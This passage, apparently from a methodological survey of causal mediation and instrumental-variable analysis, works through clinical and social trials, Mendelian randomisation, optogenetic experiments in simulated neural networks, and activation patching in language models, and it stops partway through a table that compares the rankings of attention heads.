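The lower limit of zero in the last two rows follows from the assumptions that workshops never lower confidence and confidence never harms employment, which rule out a negative indirect effect whatever the data. The upper limits are more informative. Among compliers, the workshops raised employment by an estimated 9.3 percentage points. Under the full set of assumptions, at most 7.7 of those points passed through confidence, so at least 1.6 were direct. However, these bounds ignore sampling error, which with 899 people is larger than 1.6 points in the employment comparison.

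Bounds can also address a narrower question than the size of the indirect effect. Kwon and Roth, whose test of full mediation found other pathways in two experiments, derive bounds on the average direct effect among people who would have the same mediator value with or without treatment, and for whom the whole effect of treatment is therefore direct.

Huber and Lafférs (2020), in *Bounds on direct and indirect effects under treatment/mediator endogeneity and outcome attrition*, offer a compromise between worst-case bounds and a single estimate. They start from the weights that would be correct if the measured covariates accounted for all confounding. They then let the probabilities behind those weights be wrong by up to a chosen amount and use a linear program to find the range of effects. They judge what amount is reasonable by comparing it with the influence of variables already in the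 data. They apply the method to the pay gap between American men and women, with mediators that include education and occupation. An omitted confounder that predicted gender as strongly as the strongest or second-strongest mediator does would be enough to make all the estimated effects statistically insignificant.

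## Trials and field data on people

In PROSPECT, the specialist lowered depression scores by about two points and raised the share of patients taking antidepressants by about 40 percentage points. To estimate how much of the improvement came from the drugs, Small multiplied treatment by two baseline covariates: whether the patient had ever used antidepressants, and how heavily the patient was using them at the start of the trial, on a scale from 0 to 4. The table gives the estimates in points on the Hamilton test, with 95% intervals. Negative numbers are improvements.

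| Method | Direct effect of the specialist | Effect of antidepressants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −1.67 (−3.69 to 0.36) | −1.02 (−3.40 to 1.36) |
| Instruments | −0.94 (−3.92 to 2.04) | −2.87 (−8.89 to 3.15) |

Both rows must add up to the same total effect. If p is the rise in the share of patients taking antidepressants, then

−1.67 − 1.02p = −0.94 − 2.87p

so p is about 0.39 and the total effect about −2.07. The regression therefore credits antidepressants with 0.4 of the two points, or a fifth, while the instruments credit them with 1.1 points, or just over half. That difference would matter to a clinic that is thinking of having the specialist attend only to prescriptions.

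The trial's 297 patients are too few to show whether the instrumental or the regression estimate is closer to the truth. The instrumental interval for the drug's effect runs from an improvement of almost 9 points to a worsening of 3. It is 2.5 times as wide as the regression interval, and narrowing it to the same width would take about 1,900 patients. If the regression were unbiased, chance alone would produce a gap between the two estimates at least as large as the observed one about half the time. The first-stage F is 27.13, so weak instruments are not the cause of this uncertainty.

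The instruments suggest that the regression understates the drug's benefit. This is unexpected, because confounding by patients' other illnesses would make the regression overstate it. Doctors may have prescribed the drug more readily to patients whose depression was getting worse, which would make the regression understate the benefit, but a faulty instrument or chance could also explain the difference between the two estimates.

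### How far the PROSPECT estimates move

Small's sensitivity analysis allows the specialist's direct effect or the drug's effect to vary with patients' history of antidepressant use. It removes this assumed variation from the outcome and repeats the estimation. For example, if the direct effect is assumed to be one point less beneficial for each extra category of baseline use, a treated patient two categories above the average with a score of 15 gets an adjusted score of 13. Running the two stages on the adjusted scores changes the estimated effect of antidepressants from −2.87 to 1.73, so the drug appears harmful.

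The specialist could presumably increase antidepressant use least among patients who were already heavy users. The adjustment makes treatment look better in those patients, so a rise in antidepressant use no longer seems to be associated with a larger improvement. The next table shows the effect of each assumed difference separately.

| Supposed difference | Direct effect | Effect of antidepressants |
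|---|---|---|
| None | −0.94 | −2.87 |
| Direct effect 1 point higher in past users | −1.58 | −1.24 |
| Direct effect 1 point higher per category of baseline use | −2.75 | 1.73 |
| Drug's effect 1 point higher in past users | −1.09 | −2.16 |
| Drug's effect 1 point higher per category of baseline use | −1.03 | −1.62 |
| All four | −3.63 | 5.33 |

Small tried all 16 combinations, and the estimates for antidepressants ranged from −2.87 to 5.33. In the last row, the direct effect is statistically significant, with an interval from −6.69 to −0.58. Every difference Small assumed was an increase. Two-stage estimates change in proportion to the adjustment, so decreases of the same size would move the antidepressant estimate to about −11 and the direct effect to about 1.8.

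Some of these differences are extreme. A difference of one point per category would make the direct effect differ by four points between the lightest and heaviest users, which is twice the whole effect of the programme. But a difference of about 0.6 points per category is harder to dismiss, and it would be enough to bring the estimated effect of antidepressants to zero.

The drug's effect may differ across categories, because patients who were depressed at the start of the trial despite already taking antidepressants probably benefit less from them on average. Ten Have and colleagues had considered baseline depression and suicidal thoughts as the covariates for the same trial, but antidepressants may also work differently in severe depression.

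### Tooth decay in Detroit and diarrhoea in Bangladesh

Guo and colleagues analysed a trial of 790 low-income African-American families in Detroit with children up to five years old. All the families received a 15-minute educational film about children's teeth. A random half also met an interviewer who helped them set their own goals, and they received follow-up calls over the next six months. Caregivers in this group were more likely to make sure their child brushed at bedtime, but two years later the children's teeth were not significantly better. Guo and colleagues wanted to know whether a harmful direct effect had cancelled out a benefit from brushing.

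They multiplied treatment by three baseline covariates: how often the child brushed, whether the caregiver made sure of it, and whether the caregiver provided healthy meals. Their multiplicative model gave a direct effect ratio of 1.081, or 8% more new untreated lesions. The ratio for supervised brushing was 0.595, or about 40% fewer lesions. These estimates are consistent with cancellation, but the 90% interval for brushing runs from 0.052 to 9.7, which includes anything from a 95% reduction in lesions to an almost tenfold increase.

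Guo and colleagues partly checked the exclusion restriction by testing whether the instruments predicted other habits that affect teeth: sugar-free snacks, healthy meals, checks for early signs of decay, or dental visits every six months. None of the associations was significant. The check covers only recorded habits and can miss small violations, which matter a great deal in these data. When they assumed that the instruments directly multiplied the number of lesions by up to exp(0.15), or 1.16, per unit, the ratio for brushing fell from 0.595 to 0.147.

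Their second application concerns the floods that covered two thirds of Bangladesh in 1998. The treatment is severe flooding of a household, the mediator is calorie consumption per person, and the outcome is the number of days a child had diarrhoea over the next three months. The instrument is the interaction between flooding and whether the household had little or much farmland. Flooding multiplied the days of diarrhoea by an estimated 1.69 through reduced food consumption (90% interval 1.01 to 6.24). The direct effect ratio was 1.23 (interval 0.30 to 2.41).

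This result is clearer than the one from Detroit, but it needs more assumptions. Flooding was not randomised, so the analysis assumes that flooded and unflooded households were comparable after adjusting for family size and the parents' ages and education, among other things. The interval only just excludes a ratio of 1, and a 95% interval might include it. The exclusion restriction is also doubtful, because floods also cause diarrhoea by contaminating drinking water, and families with more land may be better able to obtain clean water. Guo and colleagues checked one other path, through the mother being severely underweight, and found no significant association (p = 0.15).

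### Housing vouchers and neighbourhood poverty

In Moving to Opportunity, boys whose families received a voucher had worse mental health in adolescence. Rudolph and colleagues asked whether the change in neighbourhood poverty was responsible. They studied boys in four of the five cities who were aged 12 to 17 at the final assessment. They left out Baltimore because vouchers there did not make families more likely to move to a low-poverty neighbourhood. The outcome was major depression or an anxiety disorder in the past year.

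The first of two analyses uses the random voucher offer as the instrument for moving and has no instrument for neighbourhood poverty. The second adds an instrument for poverty, which is whether the family changed school districts after randomisation. It also turns the mediator into a yes-or-no variable for whether the family lives in a neighbourhood where fewer than 30% of residents are poor. The table shows the increase in risk from moving with a voucher, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

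| Effect | Voucher offer only | With a second instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.7 (9.3 to 16.1) | 31.3 (13.0 to 49.6) |
| Indirect, through neighbourhood poverty | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.0) | 0.7 (−0.2 to 1.7) |

In both analyses, most of the harm bypasses neighbourhood poverty. The indirect share is about 12% in the first and 2% in the second.

The narrow intervals in the first column measure sampling error on the assumption that nothing unmeasured affects both neighbourhood poverty and mental health. They also understate the uncertainty because Rudolph and colleagues filled in the missing values only once. The second analysis drops the assumption about confounding, and its interval for the direct effect is more than five times as wide. The two instruments together raise the chance of moving with a voucher to a lower-poverty neighbourhood by only 10.4 percentage points, and dividing by 0.104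 makes any error in the numerator almost ten times as large.

The two columns also cover different people, compliers in the first and double compliers in the second. Both analyses could therefore be right, with a direct effect of 12.7 points in one group and 31.3 in the other.

A change of school district is a questionable instrument because families choose it, and a parent may do so because a son is unhappy at school. A new school also means new classmates and teachers, which could affect a teenager's mental health regardless of the neighbourhood's poverty rate. Rudolph and colleagues cite earlier work on how vouchers affect adolescents through both schools and neighbourhoods. If changing schools is itself harmful, the second analysis removes one source of bias but introduces another.

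### Genetic variants as instruments

Some possible instruments vary at random without an experiment. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene by chance, so people with a variant that raises body weight should otherwise resemble people without it. Epidemiologists use such variants as instruments, a method called Mendelian randomisation. *Network Mendelian randomization* (Burgess, Daniel and colleagues, 2014) extended the method to mediation.

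The treatment in these studies is usually a trait such as body mass index, which nobody assigns, so it needs an instrument of its own. Let G_R be a variant, or a score built from several variants, that affects the treatment, and let G_M be one that affects the mediator. Three Wald ratios give the effects:

Total effect of R on Y = (effect of G_R on Y) / (effect of G_R on R)

Effect of R on M = (effect of G_R on M) / (effect of G_R on R)

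Effect of M on Y = (effect of G_M on Y) / (effect of G_M on M)

Multiplying the treatment's effect on the mediator by the mediator's effect on the outcome gives the indirect effect, and subtracting that from the total effect gives the direct effect. Multiplying a genetic variant by a baseline covariate, as PROSPECT did with random assignment, would seldom work because most variants have only a small effect on the treatment, and their product with a covariate would be an even weaker instrument for the mediator.

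Burgess and colleagues applied the method to 7,158 people in a European diabetes study to find out whether body mass index raises uric acid in the blood through C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. They scaled each genetic score to raise its own trait by one unit, which makes every denominator 1. The score for body mass index raised C-reactive protein by 0.08 and uric acid by 0.052, and the score for C-reactive protein changed uric acid by −0.01. The indirect effect is 0.08 × −0.01, or about −0.001, and the direct effect is 0.053.

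The data are too imprecise to support Burgess and colleagues' conclusion that any effect of body mass index on uric acid does not seem to pass through C-reactive protein. The standard error of the indirect effect is 0.016, so a 95% interval reaches about 0.03, more than half of the estimated total effect. The total effect has a standard error of 0.032 and is not significant. Two other estimation methods gave similar results, but all three methods use the same genetic scores, so a fault in the scores would affect all three.

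Separate instruments also let the analyst check the direction of an effect. The score for body mass index predicted C-reactive protein (p = 0.009), while the score for C-reactive protein did not clearly predict body mass index (p = 0.17). But the second estimate is very imprecise, so it gives only weak evidence that inflammation has no effect on weight.

The main threat to these studies is pleiotropy, which means that one gene affects several traits. If a variant raises body weight and separately increases inflammation, the analyst would mistake its effect on inflammation for an effect of body weight, and would report mediation where there is none. A variant for the mediator may also affect the outcome along another path, and the bias can be large because the variant's effect on the mediator is usually small. The variants explained only 1.3% of the variation in the traits in simulations designed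 to be realistic by Burgess and colleagues. They recommend using only variants whose biology is well understood. When treatment and mediator are closely related, a variant that affects just one of them may be hard to find.

The method also assumes that effects are the same for everyone. In simulations of 5,000 people each, effects averaged 1 or −1 and varied between people with a standard deviation of up to 0.4. The average estimates stayed within about 0.02 of the truth. But the effects varied independently, so their covariance, which biases a product of average effects, was zero. When Burgess and colleagues made the effects correlated, they found a slight bias in the estimated direct effect. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the covariance cannot exceed 0.16, so these simulations provide little evidence about populations in which effects vary more.

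Li and Wang propose a way to find the valid instruments among a set of candidates, some of which may be pleiotropic. They study how much the genetic variant rs610932 affects dementia risk through the activity of immune-related genes. Their method looks for a function of the mediator that reproduces the observed outcomes with as few candidates as possible acting on the outcome directly, and treats the rest as valid. This works only if more than half of the candidates are valid and each is informative about the mediator on its own. If most of them shared the same direct effect on the outcome, they would look valid. That could easily happen with neighbouring variants, which people tend to inherit together.

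### Testing assumptions and comparing methods

Huber and colleagues applied their joint test of full mediation and an unconfounded mediator to the Saudi experiment on men's beliefs and the Pakistani trial of therapy for depressed mothers. In the Saudi data on 375 men, adjusted for initial beliefs, education and employment, the test rejected this pair of assumptions (p = 0.004). Kwon and Roth had already found evidence of a direct effect there, so the rejection does not show that the mediator is also confounded. In Pakistan, the test rejected the assumptions when the mediator was a grandmother's presence in the home (p = 0.011), the relationship with the husband (p = 0.022), or both together. Huber and colleagues suggest that resilience or social skills could affect both a woman's family relationships and her control over money.

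These p-values deserve some caution. Huber and colleagues checked the test in simulations with at least 1,000 people, but the real samples had at most 516. In Pakistan, the investigators also randomised 40 districts instead of individual women. Even if the rejections are correct, they do not show how large the mediated effects are.

Researchers often compare an instrumental estimate with a conventional one and treat the difference as a measure of confounding. *Causal Mediation in Natural Experiments* (2025) does this with a lottery in Oregon that gave its winners access to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. It uses differences in the cost of taking up health care as the instrument for health care use. A substantial part of the lottery's effect on self-rated health and well-being came from greater use of health care, and the paper concludes that a conventional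 analysis would get this effect wrong. But if the cost of care affects well-being in other ways, for instance because people worry about bills, the instrumental estimate could be the worse of the two.

Agreement between the methods would not settle the matter either. In the numerical example with the two coins, the true effect of the mediator is 2 and ordinary regression gives 3.5. Suppose that the direct effect of treatment is 1 when X = 0 and 2.5 when X = 1. Treatment then raises Y by 2 in the first group and by 5.5 in the second, and the instrument gives

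(5.5 − 2) / (1.5 − 0.5) = 3.5

The two methods now give the same estimate, which is off by 1.5. Nobody knows the true mediated effect in PROSPECT, Detroit or Moving to Opportunity, so if the methods agreed there, an analyst could not tell whether their shared estimate was right or biased.

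## Simulated nervous systems in which the true effects are known

In a simulated nervous system, the researcher sets the strength of every connection and can compare each estimate with the true value. *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* (Lepperød, Stöber et al., 2023) simulates networks of up to 500 neurons. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon et al., 2024) simulates the whole brain of a fruit fly. Both papers try to estimate how much one neuron's activity changes another's.

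Recordings alone seldom show whether one neuron affects another, because they usually cover only a small share of an animal's neurons. An unrecorded neuron that drives two recorded ones makes them fire together even if neither affects the other. Neuroscientists can also stimulate neurons with a technique called optogenetics. They genetically modify neurons to produce a light-sensitive protein, after which a pulse of light makes those neurons more likely to fire. If the pulses come at random times, they share no cause with the brain's own activity, so light looks like a natural instrument.

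In mediation terms, the light is the instrument Z, the source neuron is the mediator M and the target neuron is the outcome Y. Both studies estimate only the effect of M on Y. A full mediation analysis would also need a treatment, such as an image shown to the animal, and an estimate of its effect on the source neuron.

### Why broad light is not a valid instrument

Lepperød and colleagues begin with three neurons, A, B and C. Light stimulates A and B, but only B drives C. Because the light makes A and B fire together, an ordinary regression wrongly indicates that A drives C. The cross-correlation histogram, a common method that counts how often one neuron fires shortly after another, gives the same wrong result.

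Using the light as an instrument would not solve the problem, because the light also affects C through B, which violates the exclusion restriction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pulse makes A fire 80% of the time and B 50% of the time, and that a spike in B raises C's chance of firing by 20 percentage points. The pulse then raises C's chance by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The Wald ratio for A is 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125, although A has no effect on C.

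A narrower beam helps less than one might expect. Light intensity falls roughly with the square of the distance from the source, but the number of neurons at that distance grows with the square, and each neuron's response falls more slowly than the light intensity. Lepperød and colleagues calculate that total activation is greater at 0.5 mm from the source than at 0.1 mm. Dimmer pulses still affect many distant neurons that were already close to firing.

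The same problem arises in any network where an intervention changes several units at once, as a steering vector does in a language model. Randomising the intervention identifies the units' combined effect, but not the effect of any one unit.

### The refractory period as an instrument

For a few milliseconds after firing, a neuron is refractory, and no amount of light can make it fire again. If A fired just before a pulse, the pulse can still activate B but not A. Comparing these pulses with the others shows what A's spikes contribute.

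Let Z be 1 if the source neuron fired in the two milliseconds before the pulse, and 0 otherwise. M records whether it fired in the two milliseconds after the pulse began, and Y whether the target fired in the two milliseconds after that. The estimate is again a Wald ratio:

(E[Y | Z = 0] − E[Y | Z = 1]) / (E[M | Z = 0] − E[M | Z = 1])

In the invented example, B responds to half of the pulses whether or not A is refractory. C therefore fires equally often in both cases, and the estimate for A is correctly zero. When B is refractory, C's chance of firing falls by 0.1, so the estimate for B is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, which is also correct.

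This works only if chance determines whether the source neuron has just fired. When the whole network is busy, A is more likely to have just fired and C is more likely to fire anyway. If this makes C's chance of firing 0.02 higher on pulses that arrive while A is refractory, the estimate for A becomes −0.02 / 0.8 = −0.025. The simulation showed an error of this kind, with the instrument giving the right effect for B but a slightly negative one for A.

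Lepperød and colleagues correct for this by adding difference-in-differences, which subtracts the target's firing in the preceding two-millisecond window. If the busy network had already raised C's chance of firing by 0.02 in that window, the subtraction removes the error. The correction assumes the difference would have stayed the same from one window to the next. With it, the estimate for A was close to zero, and the estimate for B also became more accurate.

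The refractory period does not perfectly satisfy the exclusion restriction, because the spike that makes a neuron refractory also acts on that neuron's targets. In the simulation this influence lasts five milliseconds, long enough to overlap with the window in which the target's response is counted. The overlap cannot create an effect where there is no connection, but it can distort the estimated strength of a real connection.

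### Errors in larger networks

Lepperød and colleagues then simulated 200 connected neurons, half of them excitatory and half inhibitory, and stimulated five. The combined method had smaller errors than the alternatives when the shared background input was moderate, but its errors grew as that input became stronger. The error of the cross-correlation method seemed to shrink as the input grew, but only because its estimates all moved towards zero, and it remained worse at identifying which neurons were connected.

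In another 480 networks, which differed in size, stimulation and connection strength, the combined method had significantly smaller errors than every other method. Stronger light made the combined method more accurate. A ready neuron responds more often to a strong pulse than to a weak one, while a refractory neuron responds to neither, so stronger light makes refractoriness a stronger instrument.

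The method needed about a million pulses for its estimates to settle, which would take 14 hours at the simulated average of one pulse every 50 milliseconds. Errors increased with the share of neurons that the light stimulated. When Lepperød and colleagues made the light spread as it would in brain tissue, errors rose as the network grew from 100 to 500 neurons. The ordinary methods did badly here, and their estimates mostly reflected how readily each source neuron responded to light. Lepperød and colleagues conclude that their method suits small or sparsely connected systems, or experiments that stimulate only a few neurons, but not densely stimulated mammalian cortex.

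In a network of 120 neurons, difference-in-differences estimated the effects of inhibitory connections with larger errors when it used the instrument than when it used ordinary regression. An inhibitory neuron has a visible effect only when its target would otherwise have fired. A target that fires ten times a second has a 2% chance of firing in any two-millisecond window, so even complete inhibition lowers that chance by only two percentage points.

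An earlier simulation gave a more favourable result. In a preprint with the same title, Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2018) simulated 1,250 neurons and stimulated 800 of them. After 30,000 pulses, the instrumental variable estimates explained 77% of the variation in the true connection strengths, compared with 1% for cross-correlation. Among unconnected pairs, the false positive rate was 99.4% for cross-correlation and 0.2% for the instrumental variable method. However, they had tuned the network so that its neurons fired out of step, which makes refractoriness close to random.

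### Random lasers and a simulated fly brain

Pospisil and colleagues propose lasers whose brightness varies at random from one moment to the next, each acting on chosen neurons. In their model, the activity r of all neurons at time t is

r(t) = W r(t − 1) + V L(t) + e(t)

where L is the brightness of the lasers, V is their effect on the neurons and e is everything else that drives the brain. The entries of W are the direct effects of neurons on one another over one time step, and Pospisil and colleagues call the full set of these effects the "effectome". Multiplying W by itself gives the effects that pass through one intermediate neuron. If A changes B by 0.5 per unit and B changes C by 0.4, A changes C by 0.2 along that route.

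For one laser and one source neuron, the estimate is

Cov(Y(t + 1), L(t)) / Cov(M(t), L(t))

This is the Wald ratio for a continuous instrument. The other inputs e may be related across neurons and over time in any way, as long as they are unrelated to the lasers.

Estimating the effects of several source neurons requires at least as many independent lasers. If one laser raises the activity of both A and B by 1 and the target's activity by 2, the two effects must add up to 2, but they could be 2 and 0, or 1 and 1. This is the problem of a trial that randomises only the treatment. Suppose a second laser raises A by 1, B by 0.5 and the target by 1. The equations are then

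a + b = 2

a + 0.5b = 1

and their solution is b = 2 and a = 0. Imprecise pushes can therefore be enough if they differ sufficiently from one another and the researcher records every neuron on which they act directly.

In a small simulation, two neurons have no effect on each other, but a slowly drifting signal drives both. As the recording gets longer, the least-squares estimate of the effect settles on a positive value, while the instrumental estimate approaches the true value of zero.

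The full simulation has 121,327 neurons. Pospisil and colleagues took the connections from the connectome, a map of the synapses in a fly's brain, and made each effect proportional to the number of synapses. They stimulated one neuron and recorded all the others. The instrumental estimates were right on average, but they converged very slowly. Even with the longest recording, they were less accurate than assuming the neuron had no effect on any other.

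The reason is the number of possible targets. Only about 0.01% of neuron pairs in the fly share a synapse, so an average neuron directly affects about 12 others. Suppose each of those 12 effects is 1 and every estimate has a standard error of 0.1. Each real effect is easy to detect, but the squared errors over all 121,327 estimates add up to about 1,213, while the squared true effects total 12. Reducing the total squared error to 12 would take about 100 times as much data. A researcher who tests one unit against thousands of possible targets will face this difficulty in any network, even with a perfect instrument.

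### The wiring diagram as a prior

Pospisil and colleagues reduce the error by using the connectome as a prior, an initial guess that the data can overrule. The prior for each effect is centred on a value proportional to the number of synapses, with a negative sign for inhibitory ones. It is narrow for pairs without a synapse and wider for connected pairs. For a single effect, the result is a weighted average:

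(v × b + s² × μ) / (v + s²)

where b is the instrumental estimate, s² is its sampling variance, μ is the centre of the prior and v is the prior's variance.

For an unconnected pair with μ = 0 and v = 0.01, an estimate of 3 shrinks to 0.03 if the sampling variance is 1. If the wiring diagram has missed a real effect of 3, more data can still reveal it. With 10,000 times as much data, the sampling variance falls to 0.0001 and an estimate of 3 shrinks only to 2.97.

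In the whole-brain simulation, the prior reduced the total squared error at least tenfold at every recording length. With the longest recording, the estimates explained more than 90% of the variation in the true effects. The gain would probably be smaller in a real experiment, because Pospisil and colleagues drew the true effects from the prior and chose its best settings in advance. The sizes of the effects varied, but pairs without a synapse never had an effect. In a separate simulation with a completely wrong prior, the estimates still converged on the true values, given enough data.

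Evidence from living animals suggests that wiring helps predict the effects of perturbing neurons but is not enough on its own. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated neurons in worms and measured the signals between 23,433 pairs. The signals differed from predictions based on anatomy, partly because neurons also communicate without synapses. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tested how well models of mouse cortex could predict the change in a mouse's chance of licking in a task when light was used to perturb its neurons. A model with realistic connections between cell types was wrong by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for a model without them. Adding a preference for sparse connections did not improve the predictions.

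The weights of an artificial network specify its wiring exactly. But most layers of a language model connect every input to every output, so the wiring rules out far fewer effects than it does in a fly. It still prevents later layers from affecting earlier ones within a single forward pass.

Wiring can also help researchers choose which neurons to study first. Pospisil and colleagues looked for the patterns of activity that the fly's connections would sustain most strongly. For the top ten patterns, about 50 neurons accounted for most of each pattern, so an experiment could start with a small group.

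### When the dynamics are not linear

Because real neurons do not respond in proportion to their inputs, Pospisil and colleagues also applied their linear estimator to a more realistic model, in which neurons spike and combine their inputs nonlinearly. The estimates converged on the Jacobian, a table of how much a tiny change in each neuron would change every other neuron, given the brain's current state.

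Suppose a target's activity is the square of the source's activity. A small random push to the source then has an effect of 2 per unit when the source is at 1 and 6 per unit when it is at 3. If the source spends equal time in both states during the recording, the estimate is 4, which is wrong for both states. Pospisil and colleagues recommend the weakest stimulation that gives a usable signal, because a strong push averages over more states.

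The effect of a small push can also differ greatly from that of a large change. Moving the source from 3 to 0 lowers the target by 9, but the small-push effect of 6 per unit would predict a fall of 18. An indirect effect depends on the mediator's whole shift from M(0) to M(1), so a correct estimate for small pushes can still give the wrong indirect effect.

Effects between real neurons depend on what the animal is doing. *Single-Cell Perturbations Reveal Selective Modulation of Causal Connectivity During Decision-Making* describes an experiment that stimulated single neurons in mice during a virtual-reality task, and in some sessions stimulated the same neurons again afterwards with the screen dark. The effects of neurons on one another changed during decision-making.

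### Tests in living animals

Lepperød and colleagues knew of no animal data with known effects on which to test their method. In their 2018 preprint, they tried the refractory instrument on hippocampal recordings from two mice. The estimates correlated only 0.34 with those from cross-correlation, and the data could not show which were right. Because the light seldom triggered a spike, they also counted a neuron as refractory for 7.5 milliseconds after firing, although the true period was about 4. The 2023 paper omits this analysis.

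The proposed fly experiment requires researchers to select a small group of neurons, stimulate each one independently, record their voltages fast enough to capture their interactions, and match the neurons to the wiring diagram. In 2024, the technology for each step existed, but nobody had combined them in a fly. In *Connectomes*, a review of research on wiring diagrams, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) still called integrating the diagrams with measurements of function and behaviour a major challenge.

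Light that stimulates many neurons has worked better as an instrument for the activity of a whole brain region. *An instrumental variable method for point processes* (Jiang, Chen and Ding, 2023) analysed 160 trials on eight mice. In a random half of the trials, a one-second pulse of light stimulated the olfactory bulb, which receives signals from the nose. The outcome was activity in the piriform cortex, where the brain perceives odours. Because the mediator is the activity of the whole bulb, the light can stimulate many neurons there without violating the exclusion restriction, as long as it has no direct effect on the cortex.

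The instrumental estimates showed that a spike in the bulb increases activity in the cortex for less than a tenth of a second and then reduces it for a few tenths. These estimates agreed with the experimenters' conclusions, while those from a regression without the instrument did not. The experimenters' analysis and the instrumental analysis used data from the same experiment, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The instrumental method also assumes that unmeasured activity adds to the cortex's response without changing the effect of the bulb.

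Researchers can avoid much of the exclusion problem by aiming light at individual neurons, although current methods require them to hold the animal's head still. The main obstacle is then the number of possible targets. Morra, Fouke and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal photostimulation selection for iterative activity maps*, stimulated combinations of neurons in zebrafish larvae and asked how few trials would reproduce the map from the full set of trials. Their best method used activity recorded before stimulation to choose informative targets, and assumed that most connections were absent. It came close to the full map with 5% of the trials. But the full map is also an estimate, because nobody knows the true effects in the fish.

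## Experiments that overwrite activations in language models

In a language model, researchers can compute one neuron's effect on another for any prompt, rather than estimating it from noisy recordings as they must in an animal's brain. They run the prompt, run it again with one activation changed, and compare the outputs. This method, called activation patching, may make instrumental variables unnecessary.

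### The case for doing without instruments

In the numerical example of the invented trial, ill health U raised both the mediator M and the outcome, so ordinary regression estimated the mediator's effect as 3.5 instead of 2. Suppose the same equations described part of a network, with M and U as activations computed from the prompt. A researcher runs a prompt twice, the second time overwriting M with a value one unit higher. U is the same in both runs, because the prompt is the same and U does not depend on M. The outcome therefore rises by exactly 2, and the researcher can measure this effect from one prompt without knowing that U exists.

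This works because the computation is deterministic. Asiaee notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) that the prompt and the intervention together determine every activation and the output. Language models do pick words at random when they write text, but patching experiments usually measure a score or probability that the model computes before that pick. Software can also record every activation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) consider the difficulties almost the opposite of those in most causal analysis, because researchers know the causal model down to each parameter and can intervene as often as they like, but the parameters have no obvious meaning.

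Overwriting also removes confounding of the mediator. Earlier activations normally determine M, but they no longer influence it once it is overwritten with a fixed value. That value can come from a run on the other prompt, which gives the mixed outcome Y(1, M(0)) that a trial cannot observe for a known patient. Vig and colleagues introduced this approach to language models in 2020.

Patching therefore measures the effect of an overwrite on a particular prompt without requiring an exclusion restriction, a limit on how effects vary, or a large sample. Instruments are for researchers who cannot set the mediator themselves, such as those with only stored activations.

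### The two directions of patching

A patching experiment compares two prompts, usually an original or "clean" prompt and an altered one. Let R = 1 be the clean prompt and R = 0 the altered one. Researchers call one version of the experiment denoising, because it restores a clean activation in the altered run:

1. Run the clean prompt and store the activation M(1).
2. Run the altered prompt and record the outcome, Y(0, M(0)).
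3. Run the altered prompt again, write in M(1), and record the outcome, Y(0, M(1)).
4. Subtract the outcome in step 2 from the outcome in step 3.

The result is the pure indirect effect. The other version, noising, puts an altered activation into the clean run:

1. Run the altered prompt and store the activation M(0).
2. Run the clean prompt and record the outcome, Y(1, M(1)).
3. Run the clean prompt again, write in M(0), and record the outcome, Y(1, M(0)).
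4. Subtract the outcome in step 3 from the outcome in step 2.

This gives the natural indirect effect with the treatment on. In both versions, the parts of the network that depend on the overwritten activation change with it, and the other parts keep the values the prompt produced.

Vig and colleagues wrote the activation from the "man" prompt into the run with "nurse". With "man" as the treatment, they therefore computed the pure indirect effect, which they called the natural indirect effect, as Pearl had. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports that noising has since become the more common choice, and uses "natural indirect effect" only for what noising computes. The natural indirect effects that two papers report for the same component can therefore be different quantities.

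### When the two directions disagree

Suppose the outcome depends on a mediator m and on b, which stands for everything in the network that bypasses m:

Y = 2m + b − 1.5mb

Both m and b are 0 on the altered prompt and 1 on the clean one. The four runs give these outcomes:

| Run | m | b | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered prompt with the clean m | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Clean prompt with the altered m | 0 | 1 | 1 |
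| Clean prompt | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Denoising gives a pure indirect effect of 2 − 0 = 2, and noising gives a natural indirect effect of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The mediated interaction is the natural indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect, 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The direct effect is 1 − 0 = 1. The pure indirect effect, direct effect and mediated interaction add up to the total effect, 2 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5.

The negative interaction means that m and b are partly redundant. Restoring m has a large effect when b is missing, but removing m has little effect when b is present. The 2 measures the effect of restoring m by itself, and the 0.5 measures the effect of disabling m in the working model.

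Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, always have a bypass of this kind. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so information can pass around any one component. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that noising always measures the pure indirect effect plus the mediated interaction. They also give a formula for the interaction:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

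Here δ_M is the change in the mediator's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in the bypass. H̄ contains the second derivatives of the outcome, averaged over the region between the four runs. The size of the interaction is therefore at most the product of the size of δ_M, the size of δ_B, and the greatest curvature in that region. If the rest of the network is linear there, the interaction is zero.

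In the toy case, the relevant second derivative is −1.5 and both changes are 1, so the interaction is −1.5. If a smaller edit to the prompt moved m and b only from 0 to 0.1, the interaction would be −1.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.015. The pure indirect effect would be 0.2 and the natural indirect effect 0.185, so the effects measured in the two directions would nearly agree. This helps explain why direct and indirect effects roughly added up in Vig and colleagues' experiments, which changed only one pronoun, from "she" to "he".

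### How often the rankings change

Researchers often use patching to rank a model's components by importance. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked every head once by its pure indirect effect and once by its natural indirect effect, then calculated the correlation between the rankings.

| Task | Model | Change to the prompt | Rank correlation |
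|---|---|---|---|
| Make a verb agree with its subject | GPT-2 small | Singular to plural | 0.996 |
| Name the indirect object | GPT-2 small | Names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | Gender cue changed | 0.603 |
| Give a later year | GPT-2 small | Year changed to end in 01 | 0.513 |
| Name the indirect object | GPT-2 small | All names replaced | 0.509 |
| Name the indirect object | GPT-2 medium | All names replaced | 0.15 |
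| Give a later year | GPT-2 XL | Year changed to end in 01 | 0.10 |

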